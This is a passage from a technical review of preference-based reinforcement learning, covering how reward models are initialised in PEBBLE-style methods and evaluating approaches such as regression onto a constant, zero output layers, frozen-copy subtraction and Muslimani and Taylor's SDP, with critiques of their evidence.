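With a reward of c = 0.4 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 3.8 over 10 steps and 25.4 over 100 steps, so an agent that could finish its task in 10 steps gets a higher return by delaying. In PEBBLE, a high reward for finishing cannot make up the difference, because the tanh caps every reward at 1. Raising the last reward from 0.4 to 1 adds less than 0.6 to the 10-step return. Only lower rewards before the task is finished would remove the incentive to delay.

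At c = −0.4 the values are −3.8 and −25.4, so the agent benefits from ending the episode any way it can, including by falling over. Whether a positive or negative constant is less harmful depends on the task. The imitation library's documentation gives MountainCar and CartPole as examples. A negative constant encourages success in MountainCar, where an episode ends when the car reaches the top, but it encourages failure in CartPole because the episode ends when the pole falls.

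Researchers have studied the same problem in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from an expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and finds that learned rewards can overcome both if they can be either positive or negative. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that penalising every step can suit tasks where speed matters but may not suit survival tasks, which need more exploration early in training.

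The 2020 remedy does not carry over directly to preferences. A reward model with a tanh output can already give positive or negative rewards. But comparisons between segments of equal length cannot detect a constant added to every reward, whereas the classifier in imitation learning scores each piece of behaviour separately. The simplest protection is to use episodes of fixed length, where adding such a constant does not change the best policy.

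### A constant reward gives no direction

When every state and action gives the same reward and episodes have a fixed length, every policy has the same return. SAC's entropy bonus then determines the best policy, which is to act uniformly at random. The agent is no longer drawn to states where the initial reward happens to be high, but the reward doesn't guide its exploration either.

Random movement explores a large space much less effectively than a small one. An agent moving at random takes about 250 steps on average to get from one corner of a 7-by-7 grid to the opposite corner, and about 25,000 on an open 50-by-50 grid. Verma and Kambhampati say that uniform initial rewards improve exploration and produce more diverse trajectories, but they report returns and not a measure of coverage. Their grids are also small enough for an agent moving at random to cover them well.

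Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) show the problem on a larger map in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their 50-by-50 grid has four rooms joined by openings one cell wide, and the agent starts each trajectory in the same corner. They trained the agent with a constant task reward of zero, using PPO, a standard algorithm that explores by sampling actions from its own policy. Over 2.5 million steps, the agent's visits remained concentrated around the starting room. When they placed a reward of 1 in the opposite corner, PPO's average score over five seeds was zero.

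In PEBBLE, unsupervised pretraining directs early exploration by teaching the agent to seek unfamiliar states. If SAC then trained on exactly constant rewards, it would gradually replace the pretrained policy with random actions. PEBBLE's order of steps prevents this because the first labels make the rewards uneven early enough.

### Random rewards as a way to explore

Verma and Kambhampati note that some researchers consider random initial rewards a useful source of exploration, and they agree that such rewards can help produce diverse trajectories.

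Mahankali and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. Their method, Random Latent Exploration (RLE), adds a random reward to the task reward:

$$F(s,z) = \phi(s)\cdot z$$

Here φ is a network that maps a state to a vector, and z is a random vector of the same length. Each z makes different parts of the environment attractive. The algorithm draws a new z for each trajectory, or after a set number of steps, and gives it to the policy and the value network as an input.

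In the four-room grid, trajectories with different z reached all four rooms. When the reward was in the far corner, RLE scored 0.6 on average, while PPO and RND scored zero. On 57 Atari games, RLE was more likely than not to outscore each of the three comparison methods, with 95% confidence. It also improved on PPO across nine robot-control tasks. But on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game known for very rare rewards, it scored only 79, against 2,077 for PPO and 4,407 for RND.

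An untrained reward model resembles F with a fixed z, and the reasons for RLE's success mostly do not apply to it.

The reward has to depend on the state. When Mahankali and colleagues replaced the reward function F with noise unrelated to the state, performance fell significantly. An untrained reward model meets this condition.

The agent also needs many draws. If each draw favours one of four rooms at random, a single draw misses the room that matters 75% of the time, while 20 draws all miss it only 0.3% of the time. Mahankali and colleagues point out that a high reward in an unreachable place does no lasting harm because the next trajectory brings a new z. With a fixed draw, the agent would keep trying to reach that place until the teacher's labels corrected the reward.

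The policy needs z as an input to identify the current draw. Without it, performance dropped on *Venture*, another game with rare rewards. The random rewards for any state average to zero over all z, so a policy without z has no consistent reward to follow. A fixed draw avoids this problem, but it sends the agent to the same places every time.

RLE adds its random reward to a true task reward, with a weight of 0.01 in the Atari games, whereas in preference-based learning the arbitrary initial values are part of the only reward the agent has.

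Mahankali and colleagues did not test a single fixed z, so no direct comparison exists. Their results support adding random rewards that change throughout training, but not leaving the reward model's initial values in place. Different seeds send agents to different places, but each agent trains with only one seed, so the variety appears as differences between runs, which Verma and Kambhampati complain about.

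### Drawing rewards from a posterior

Posterior sampling offers a more principled reason to act on random rewards. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, draws one, acts as if it were true, and updates the distribution with what it learns. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this to comparisons:

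1. The algorithm draws two reward functions independently, each with its own model of how actions change the state.
2. It computes the best policy for each draw and runs both policies.
3. The teacher compares the two resulting trajectories.
4. The algorithm updates both distributions and draws again.

Before the first comparison, the two sampled reward functions are as arbitrary as an untrained reward model. However, they usually differ from each other, so the teacher is more likely to see different behaviour. The algorithm discards both after one comparison.

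The three-state example shows why discarding sampled rewards matters. There, the reward for B stayed at 0.6, so the agent kept going back to B. Under posterior sampling, the reward for B stays uncertain, so one draw might give 0.6 and the next −0.2. Eventually one trajectory visits B and the other does not, and the teacher's choice between them provides the missing information about B's reward.

Novoseller and colleagues prove that the average regret, the shortfall in reward compared with the best policy, approaches zero as learning continues. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, fixed-length episodes, and a preference probability that rises linearly with the difference in total reward, unlike in the Bradley-Terry model. It also relies on a distribution that the algorithm can update exactly by Bayesian linear regression, and a neural reward model provides no such distribution.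 *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* extends posterior sampling to agents that start with a stored set of comparisons, possibly from an unreliable rater, and then explore online.

Driss and colleagues tested a common substitute for the posterior, an ensemble of networks with different random starting weights. They gave each agent in a population its own network. After training on the same labels, the networks predicted very similar rewards, and on the walking tasks the population performed much like the single QPA agent. On the navigation task, the population did better with four comparisons, with a mean return of −321 against QPA's −406, but with ten the two were almost equal. The standard deviations over five seeds are large enough that chance could explain the early difference. If the difference is real, separate random starts help for only the first few labels.

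### Coverage near the current policy

Varied behaviour helps the reward model only if the comparisons cover the states where the agent will use the model's predictions. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that reward models were reliable on trajectories similar to those in the labelled comparisons, but less reliable when the policy explored beyond them. Errors close to the current policy were directly harmful because the next policy update depended on those predictions.

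Proximal Policy Exploration encourages the agent to visit poorly sampled regions near its current behaviour. It then queries the teacher on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories, so that the reward model learns about new regions without losing accuracy in old ones. On continuous control tasks, it used both feedback and environment steps more efficiently than the baseline methods.

Predicted rewards depend most on the initial weights for unfamiliar trajectories, so wider coverage and better initialisation address some of the same errors. Coverage near the policy would reveal a false peak in predicted reward a few steps away before the agent had spent long there. A more distant peak could keep attracting the agent through its Q-values, and the teacher would see clips from it only once the agent had come close.

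## Making predicted rewards constant before training

A reward model that predicts the same reward everywhere has no arbitrary peaks to attract the agent. A network with all its weights set to zero does this, but comparisons can never train it. Verma and Kambhampati instead train an ordinary network to output a constant at states the agent has already visited. Small changes to the network's structure can make the rewards exactly constant at every state, but researchers have barely tested these changes in preference-based learning.

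### Why all-zero and all-one weights fail

Take a very small reward model, with one input x, one hidden ReLU unit and no biases:

$$\hat r(x) = w \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(v x)$$

The teacher compares two one-step segments, x = 2 and x = 1, and prefers x = 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the difference between the two rewards. The effect of w is ReLU(2v) − ReLU(v), which is zero when v = 0. The effect of v is proportional to w, so it is zero when w = 0. Training therefore never changes either weight if both start at zero.

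A full-sized network fails in the same way. When all its weights and biases are zero, every hidden unit outputs zero for every input, so the output weights get no gradient. The hidden layers get none either, because their gradients pass through the output weights. Only the output bias can still change the predictions, but it adds the same amount to every step's reward, which cancels between segments of equal length. Sigmoid units would output 0.5 for every input, so the gradients of the two segments would again cancel. Adam doesn't help, since it only rescales gradients.

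If all weights start at one, the units in a layer produce the same output and get the same gradient, so they stay identical after every update. A layer of 256 units is then equivalent to a single unit. Such a network can only represent a reward that always rises, or always falls, as one weighted sum of the inputs grows. It could not learn, for example, that a medium walking speed is best.

All-one weights also produce very large outputs. In a network with three layers of 256 ReLU units and all biases equal to one, the raw output is at least 65,793 for any input. The final tanh turns this into a reward of 1 with a slope of zero, so the network cannot train. If the biases are zero instead, the reward is not constant, because it is 0 where the inputs sum to a negative number and 1 almost everywhere else.

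Very small random weights avoid the exact cancellation. In the same network without biases, making all four sets of weights ten times smaller makes the output 10,000 times smaller, but it also makes each weight's gradient 1,000 times smaller. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, warn that weights close to zero make training extremely slow. Adam would make up for much of this slowdown.

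### Regressing onto a constant

Verma and Kambhampati keep the ordinary random weights and add one training phase:

1. The agent explores with its novelty bonus, as in PEBBLE, and stores its trajectories.
2. Before the first query, the reward model trains to predict a non-zero constant ε at every stored state, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \sum_{\tau_j} \sum_{i} \big\lVert \hat r(s_i) - \varepsilon \big\rVert_2$$

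3. PEBBLE continues as usual, starting with the first batch of labels.

They apply this loss "only once". A single gradient step would hardly flatten the rewards, so this presumably means a single round of training. The teacher does no extra work. Verma and Kambhampati point out on their workshop poster that the agent also needs no extra trajectories if the algorithm already has a pretraining phase.

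When the prediction is a single number, the norm in the loss is the absolute error, whose gradient stays the same size however close the prediction is to the target. The predictions would keep overshooting unless the learning rate falls, so squared error is probably a better choice. If the reward model takes actions as well as states, the regression should also include actions that the agent did not take. Resetting Adam before training on the first labels is also worthwhile, because after a regression with squared error its running estimates reflect very small gradients, and the first steps on real labels could be several times larger than intended.

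The three-state example, in which B kept its high initial reward after one label and attracted the agent, shows what the regression can achieve. Suppose we add a fourth state, D, which the agent has never visited and whose reward starts at 0.7. D resembles C, so whenever training changes C's reward, D's reward changes by half as much.

| State | Initial reward | After the label, without regression | After regression onto 0.4 | After regression and the label |
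|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D (unvisited) | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

After the regression, one label is enough to make A the best of the three visited states, as the teacher wants. But the regression raised C's predicted reward by 0.4, which raised D's by 0.2, to 0.9, so D still has a higher reward than A after the label. An agent that reaches D will stay there until the teacher compares clips of it.

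### What remains at unvisited states

Zhang and colleagues derived how much of a network's initial output survives a regression. Their result holds for very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. Write $f_0$ for the initial function and X for the training inputs. The trained network is then

$$f(x) = g(x) + \big[f_0(x) - \tilde f_0(x)\big]$$

Here g is the function the network would have learned if its initial output had been zero everywhere. The function $\tilde f_0$ is what it would have learned from the same zero start if its targets had been the values of $f_0$ at X. At a visited state, $\tilde f_0$ equals $f_0$, so the bracket is zero. At other states, the bracket is the part of the initial function that can't be predicted from its values at the visited states. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be mainly rapid variation between nearby inputs, which would appear as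 small, sharp peaks in a reward model.

The first term can also vary between states. In the example, a network that started at zero would learn a reward of 0.4 at C but only 0.2 at D. On average over many seeds, a positive constant would therefore make the unfamiliar state D look worse than the familiar ones, and a negative constant would make it look better. Regressing onto zero and then adding a fixed offset to every reward would remove this systematic gap, but the random remainder would persist.

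On a dataset of house prices, the formula closely predicted the outputs of a network with 100,000 hidden units for houses outside the training set. A reward model with 256 units per layer is far narrower, so the formula is only a rough guide to its behaviour. Still, it suggests that in robot tasks, regression flattens the rewards least in the states the agent most needs to reach, because the states a robot visits while flailing around in pretraining differ a lot from those of a robot that walks well.

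This makes the held-out sample of unvisited states the most important place to check the result. For two 50-step segments in those states, the predicted preference stays between 45% and 55% only if their average rewards per step differ by less than 0.004.

A low spread in predicted rewards does not guarantee that the network can still learn. The regression could in principle flatten the rewards by making the hidden units' outputs independent of the input, which would leave the network almost as hard to train as one with all-zero weights. A simple test is to train a copy of the network on a few made-up comparisons and see whether it can fit them.

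### The gridworld experiments

Verma and Kambhampati tested the method on grids of 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move up, down, left or right. The true reward is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal in the bottom right corner, so on the small grid it ranges from about −8.5 at the start to 0 at the goal. A scripted teacher that makes no mistakes answers the comparisons, and the agent learns with PEBBLE, using DQN instead of SAC. The agent explores for 15 episodes before the regression, which uses ε = 0.4.

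The small-grid experiment compared five ways of initialising the reward model: the regression, Xavier-uniform weights, orthonormal weights, all zeros and all ones. All other settings were the same, and each result is an average over three runs. After the regression, almost every cell had a predicted reward of 0.4. The regression led to better returns overall than the other four methods. Its returns also varied less between runs than those of any other method except all zeros, which performed poorly.

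On the large grid, they compared the regression only with Kaiming-uniform weights, and the regression again led to higher returns. They concede that the predicted rewards on this grid were "not truly uniform", but describe them as more consistent at unseen states, far from the start, apparently compared with the Kaiming model's.

Some of the variation between runs is probably due to luck, because agents did better when their random initial rewards happened to steer them towards the goal. Making the initial rewards constant removes both the helpful and the harmful random starts. This should make results more consistent, but it raises average performance only if the harmful starts hurt performance more than the helpful ones improve it.

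### How much the results support

Three runs are too few to establish that the regression reduces variation. If returns follow a normal distribution, the standard deviations of two groups of three runs must differ by a factor of more than six to be significantly different at the 5% level. The averages are also uncertain, because they depend on how many lucky seeds each group contains. If one seed in four initially favours the correct corner, three runs would include no lucky seed 42% of the time, and two or more 16% of the time. Verma and Kambhampati show the returns as learning curves and report no statistical test.

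The experiments also do not show that the constant has to differ from zero. The network with all-zero weights did badly because comparisons cannot train it, and it would have done so whatever its initial rewards were. A fair test would train an ordinary network to output zero. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a simulated walking robot, and the network did significantly better than one with all-zero weights. Verma and Kambhampati report results only for a constant of 0.4, so they do not show whether a negative constant would improve exploration, as the theory of reward shifts predicts.

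There is also no control for the extra training. The regression changes the network's hidden layers as well as its predictions, and either change could affect how quickly it learns from labels. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving another group of networks the same amount of regression onto a non-constant target.

The tasks are also unusually favourable to a constant start. The grids are small, and the true reward changes with every step towards the goal, so the teacher can find a difference between almost any two clips. Verma and Kambhampati chose grids to display the predicted rewards, and planned to move on to walking robots and robot arms. The benefit on those tasks could be smaller if the reward model starts with PyTorch's default weights, since these already produce a much smaller spread of predicted rewards than Kaiming weights.

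Neither a replication nor the planned robot experiments appear to have been published. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the method in two sentences, as a way to stop the policy from fitting random differences in the initial rewards, and adds no new evidence. Muslimani and Taylor also train a reward model to predict a single value before the first label, but their aim is to mark random behaviour as bad, and they do not cite the gridworld paper.

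### A zero output layer

The programmer can make the initial predicted reward exactly constant without any regression by drawing the hidden layers' weights at random as usual and setting only the output weights to zero. The raw output then equals the output bias for every input, including states the agent has not visited. For a reward of 0.4 after the tanh, the bias has to be 0.424.

Unlike an all-zero network, this one can learn from comparisons because its hidden units respond differently to different states. In the one-unit model, suppose v = 1, w = 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The teacher's preference for x = 2 over x = 1 raises w to 0.05, so the model ranks the two correctly. The hidden weight v stays at 1 on this step because its gradient is multiplied by w, which was 0. On the second step, w rises to 0.099 and v to 1.002. The hidden layers therefore learn slowly at first, then faster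 as the output weights grow.

In a larger network, write φ(x) for the outputs of the last hidden layer and η for the learning rate. After one step of plain gradient descent on one label, starting from a reward of zero, the predicted reward is approximately

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\phi(x)\cdot\Big(\sum_t \phi(x_t^{\text{preferred}}) - \sum_t \phi(x_t^{\text{rejected}})\Big)$$

A state gets a high reward if its hidden outputs resemble those of the preferred segment more than those of the rejected one. The random weights still determine which states have similar hidden outputs, so models initialised with different seeds will generalise somewhat differently from the same label. Before the teacher gives any labels, however, each model predicts the same reward for every state.

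*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) trains a policy network from preferences. It initialises the middle layers with Xavier weights and the output layer with zeros, to avoid the symmetric weights and identical gradients of an all-zero network. The zeros make the policy choose every option equally often at first. This shows that a network can learn from preferences after such a start, but not how the start affects a reward model.

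### Subtracting the initial network

The other approach keeps a frozen copy of the initial network and subtracts its output. With θ for the current weights and θ₀ for the initial ones,

$$\hat r(x) = \tanh\big(f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0)\big)$$

Before training, θ = θ₀, so the predicted reward is zero for every input. The frozen copy has no effect on the gradient of f, so every layer can learn from the first label. In the one-unit model with v = w = 1, training on the first label raises both weights to 1.05. The predicted reward becomes 1.05 × 1.05 × x − x, or about 0.10x, twice the change that the zero output layer produced.

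The subtraction should come before the tanh. This keeps rewards between −1 and 1 and gives the tanh a slope of 1 at every state when training starts. If the subtraction came after the tanh, rewards could range from −2 to 2, and the slope would still depend on the random initial output. Adding an offset inside the tanh sets the initial reward to a constant other than zero.

The frozen copy takes up memory, and the program has to evaluate it for every reward prediction, including during relabelling. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, would also spoil the cancellation unless both copies drop the same units. *OR Else* (2026), for example, uses dropout in its language-model reward network. A zero output layer has no such problem. With either design, the loss on the first batch should be exactly log 2 for every label that names a winner, which provides a quick check.

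Evidence for the subtraction comes from research on "lazy training", in which a network's weights barely change and it behaves like a linear model. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) recommends the subtraction and credits the idea to *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) compares networks with and without it, with their outputs multiplied by different factors. The subtraction greatly improved performance on new data when the factor was large, but made no difference when the factor was small, because the initial output was then negligible next to what the network learned. If reward models behave similarly, the subtraction should help most with Kaiming weights and long segments, and much less with PyTorch's default weights.

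A variant trains both copies. Zhang and colleagues, and also Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, define the network as

$$f(x) = \tfrac{\sqrt 2}{2}\,g(x;\theta_1) - \tfrac{\sqrt 2}{2}\,g(x;\theta_2)$$

and give both copies the same random weights at the start. The factor of √2/2 keeps the early learning dynamics of a wide network the same as those of a single copy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this start sped up training and reduced the error on new house prices. It also helped a more ordinary network classify handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss and Adam, the loss and optimiser that PEBBLE uses. After one pass through the data, accuracy was above 90% on both the training and test images.

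The cancellation can also be built into a single network. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) adds two layers at the end, one containing two identical sets of units and another that subtracts one set from the other. This makes the output zero for every input, but it also cancels the gradients for all earlier layers. Those layers can't start learning until the two sets differ, a delay similar to the one caused by a zero output layer.

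### Tests with preferences

Reward networks whose output starts at exactly zero have already been used to learn from comparisons in dueling bandits, a simpler problem in which the learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out which one a person prefers. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024; not the Verma of the gridworld paper) gives the network every input feature twice and sets the initial weights so that the output is zero. The paper proves that a wide enough network then estimates the differences between rewards with bounded error, and that under some conditions the learner eventually finds the best option. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same initialisation when some of the answers arrive late or never.

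Both papers adopt the duplicated inputs for convenience in their proofs. Their loss, though, shows a practical advantage of starting at zero. It includes a penalty on the distance between the current weights and the initial ones:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

Such a penalty discourages the network from changing its predictions more than the labels require. Where there are no labels, it tends to keep predictions near their initial values, which are neutral if the initial rewards are zero but include arbitrary peaks if they are random.

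In a bandit problem, choosing one option does not affect which options are available next, so a false peak can waste a comparison but cannot trap the learner in one part of an environment. These results therefore support the claim that a learner can start with zero predicted rewards and still learn from comparisons, but they do not show how much a zero start helps an agent explore.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses something very close to a frozen copy. Its implied reward for an answer a to a prompt s is

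$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(a \mid s)$$

where π is the probability that the model gives that answer and β is a scaling factor. As *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes, this reward is zero for every answer at the start. The frozen model has a different purpose here, which is to keep the trained model close to a useful starting point. The initial probabilities that DPO subtracts come from earlier training, whereas those of a new reward model are arbitrary. DPO also has no agent that goes looking for high predicted rewards.

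For a reward model that guides an agent through a task of many steps, there seems to be no published test of either a zero output layer or a frozen copy. The frozen copy would make a particularly clean experiment. An experimenter could subtract only a fraction λ of the initial output, before the tanh:

$$\hat r(x) = \tanh\big(f(x;\theta) - \lambda f(x;\theta_0)\big)$$

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary reward model, and with λ = 1 it starts out constant. The initial weights and gradients of f are the same for every λ. An experimenter could run the same seeds with several values of λ to measure how much the initial rewards contribute to the differences between runs.

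## Starting from the lowest reward on random behaviour

A robot that moves its joints at random rarely does anything useful. Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), which Muslimani and Taylor published at ICLR 2025, uses this fact to train the reward model before the teacher answers any questions. The model learns to predict the task's lowest reward for random behaviour. The computation is almost the same as Verma and Kambhampati's regression onto a constant, but SDP's constant is meant to mark random behaviour as bad.

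The idea comes from offline learning. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added transitions without reward labels to a small labelled dataset and gave each one the lowest possible reward. This often worked better than training a reward model to fill in the missing labels.

### The procedure

1. The program collects 50,000 transitions by acting at random.
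2. It labels every transition with the minimum reward, which is zero in the walking tasks.
3. The reward model trains to predict this label, by minimising the mean squared error.
4. The labelled transitions go into the agent's replay buffer.
5. The agent acts and learns for a short time. Each new transition goes into the replay buffer with the reward model's prediction, and also into a separate pool of clips for the teacher.
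6. The comparisons begin, using PEBBLE or another method.

The method assumes that the true reward is close to its minimum at every step of the collected data. Nobody can check this without knowing the true reward, so Muslimani and Taylor rely on random actions being bad enough to satisfy the assumption.

Step 5, the agent update phase, lasts as long as the usual interval between feedback sessions, which is 20,000 steps for the walking robots and 5,000 to 10,000 for the robot arm. The phase is mainly meant to give the teacher new behaviour to compare. The random transitions never enter the pool of clips, so the teacher does not spend the first questions comparing random clips with each other. On a door-opening task, the states the agent visited after this phase had a clearly different distribution from those in the random data.

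In this phase, the agent also learns from the reward model's predictions before the first labels, which PEBBLE avoids. After the regression, any differences in predicted reward that the agent can follow are mostly in unfamiliar states, where some of the initial unevenness remains. These differences may help move the agent away from random behaviour, but in an arbitrary direction.

### Whether a label of zero is low

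A label of zero has a clear meaning if the teacher gives ratings. Muslimani and Taylor also test R-PEBBLE, a version of PEBBLE in which the teacher rates one segment at a time and the reward model learns to make its predictions for the segment add up to the rating. In this setup, 50,000 steps labelled zero are equivalent to 1,000 ratings of 50-step segments, but require no work from the teacher.

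Adding a constant to every reward does not change the comparison loss, so zero is a low reward only if the model predicts higher rewards elsewhere. Zero is the middle of a tanh's range, and states outside the random data are about as likely to start below zero as above it, so random behaviour starts with an average reward. The comparison loss also does not keep rewards on the random data at zero once training on the teacher's labels begins.

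The output function can change the rewards predicted for unfamiliar states. On six of the nine tasks, Muslimani and Taylor used tanh during the regression and then switched to a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, typically 0.01. If the raw outputs at two unfamiliar states are 0.2 and −0.2, the predicted rewards become 0.2 and −0.002. Zero is then close to the lowest reward the model predicts, and unfamiliar states get higher predicted rewards on average than random behaviour.

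How much it matters to know the true minimum also depends on the type of feedback. The label has to match the teacher's scale for ratings, but any constant that the network can output without saturating would work for comparisons. Using the true minimum can even do harm. If a task gives −1 for every step before the goal, regressing onto −1 would saturate the tanh. Shifting the rewards so that the minimum is zero avoids this.

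### Results with scripted teachers

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN. RUNE is Liang and colleagues' method of exploring where the reward models disagree, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the Q-network fits the teacher's preferences. They tested each combination on four simulated robots and five robot-arm tasks, with five seeds and a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes. The results for PEBBLE are typical. Returns on the first four tasks have a maximum of 1,000, and results on the arm tasks are success rates.

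| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SDP + PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42% | 80% |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Window-open | 200 | 34% | 54% |

SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed (measured as the area under the learning curve) in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and caused no significant loss in any. The gains were most consistent on Cartpole-swingup, Walker-walk and Hammer, where all four methods improved. On Cheetah-run and Door-lock, only PEBBLE improved.

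The published p-values match one-sided tests, which test only for improvement. With two-sided tests, 20 of the 36 gains would remain significant. Counting a gain on either of two measures also makes false positives more likely, but if SDP had no effect, chance would produce at most about four significant results. The overall benefit of SDP is therefore well established for these tasks.

The absence of clear losses is weaker evidence, because a loss can easily go undetected with only five seeds. Average final performance did fall in three cases. With RUNE, for example, the success rate on Door-lock dropped from 62% to 40%, and the uncertainty on each figure was more than 30 percentage points.

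When the teacher gave ratings instead, SDP raised R-PEBBLE's final return from 363 to 931 on Walker-walk, from 522 to 863 on Cheetah-run and from 544 to 777 on Quadruped-walk. With as few as 60 ratings, the agent performed comparably to one trained on the true reward. These results fit the idea that low labels carry more information on a rating scale, although the experiments did not compare the two kinds of feedback directly.

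The data can also come from a partly trained agent on a related task, such as standing when the target task is walking. Muslimani and Taylor tested transitions from such agents in three further experiments with comparisons. On their own tasks, the agents reached about 15–20% of a fully trained agent's score. SDP did about as well with these data as with random data from the target task.

### The study with people

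Sixteen people acted as teachers in a human study. Seven trained agents to swing up a pendulum, using 40 comparisons per agent, and twelve trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using 48. Three people did both tasks. Before comparing pairs of two-second clips, participants saw examples of good and bad behaviour and read advice on which clips to prefer. Each participant trained one agent with SDP and another with PEBBLE, which makes the design within-subjects, although Muslimani and Taylor call it "between-subjects".

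SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final performance or learning speed. On the cart task, it performed about as well with human teachers as with the scripted teacher. Both methods used the same output function in this study, unlike in some of the scripted experiments. The result is good evidence that SDP can work despite ordinary human errors and inconsistencies, at least on two simple tasks where people can easily see which clip is better.

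The study provides much weaker evidence about differences between people. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant effect of gender, age, education or a computing background, and concluded that a wide range of people can use SDP. But 12 of the 16 participants worked in AI or machine learning, and the groups were tiny. On the pendulum task, SDP agents trained by people with a computing background reached an average return of 642, against 328 for the others, but with seven participants this difference was not significant.

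### What does the work

Each ablation removes or replaces one part of SDP. Some use ratings and others use comparisons, so they are not all equally relevant to preference-based learning. The feedback type is not stated for two of the Walker-walk tests, but most of the other ablations on that task used ratings.

| Change | Task | Feedback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero weights instead of the regression | Walker-walk | Probably ratings | Much worse |
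| Regression on random noise instead of real transitions | Walker-walk | Probably ratings | Worse |
| Regression on random noise instead of real transitions | Cheetah-run | Comparisons | Worse |
| Only the regression, or only the agent update phase | Walker-walk | Ratings | Worse |
| Only the regression, or only the agent update phase | Cheetah-run | Comparisons | Worse |
| Zero labels in the replay buffer, no regression | Walker-walk | Comparisons | Final return of 104 |
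| Zero labels in the buffer never updated | Walker-walk | Ratings | Worse |
| Expert data labelled zero | Cheetah-run | Comparisons | Fails |

All-zero weights fail because a network with those weights cannot learn from the teacher, so that test does not show whether low rewards help. The noise test is more informative. Muslimani and Taylor made 50,000 fake transitions by drawing every input from a normal distribution, trained the reward model to predict zero for them, and left the agent update phase unchanged. Real robot states are unlike independent noise because joint positions and speeds depend on one another. The reward model can therefore predict the same reward across the noise but different rewards across the states the robot visits. The result shows that training the model to predict zero has to include real states.

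SDP's results do not show that the label has to be low. Testing this would require running SDP with several constants, such as 0, 0.4 and −0.4, and keeping everything else the same. If all of them worked equally well with comparisons, the benefit would come from removing the initial peaks, as in a constant start. SDP's success on the three tasks where it kept the tanh output hints at this, because zero is not a low reward under a tanh.

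Both phases contribute. With the agent update phase alone, the agent trains on the reward model's random initial rewards before the teacher has given any labels. With the regression alone, the reward model starts out flat, but the agent still behaves randomly when the teacher receives the first questions.

Placing the zero-labelled data only in the replay buffer is the closest equivalent of Yu and colleagues' original method. It gave a final return of 104 on Walker-walk, compared with 490 for full SDP and 174 for PEBBLE, so the extra data alone evidently did not produce SDP's gain. Relabelling also matters, at least with ratings. If the zeros stay in the buffer, the agent keeps training on zero reward for all the random data, even after the reward model has learned to score some of it higher.

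SDP also needs a reasonable amount of data. On Walker-walk with ratings, 5,000 random transitions gave the worst results, while 15,000 did about as well as 50,000. Cheetah-run with comparisons showed a similar pattern.

### Other differences between the methods

The choice of output function is a serious confound. Muslimani and Taylor tried tanh and leaky ReLU for every method and kept whichever gave the better final performance. PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF used leaky ReLU on every task, but SDP used tanh on Walker-walk, Hammer and Drawer-open. With SDP, all three base methods improved significantly on all three of those tasks, compared with 10 of 18 cases on the six tasks where the output functions matched.

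Tuning each method separately is a fair way to compare complete systems. The output function need not explain the gap, because the tasks also differ in other respects. But the gains on these three tasks, including the rise from 174 to 490 on Walker-walk, do not isolate the effect of the low labels. Cartpole-swingup and Quadruped-walk give cleaner evidence, because SDP more than doubled PEBBLE's return there with the same output function.

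To make the comparison fair, the baselines also received the random data, for both the agent and the reward model. This rules out the simple explanation that SDP wins by having more data, but it could also have put the baselines at a disadvantage. PEBBLE's reward model learns only from comparisons, so it can use the random data only if the teacher is shown clips from it. If the pool for the first session contains the 50,000 random steps and the 9,000 steps of unsupervised pretraining, both clips would show random behaviour in about 72% of pairs under uniform sampling. SDP keeps those clips away from the teacher, so part of its advantage may come from showing the teacher more informative pairs. Running PEBBLE without the random data would show how much.

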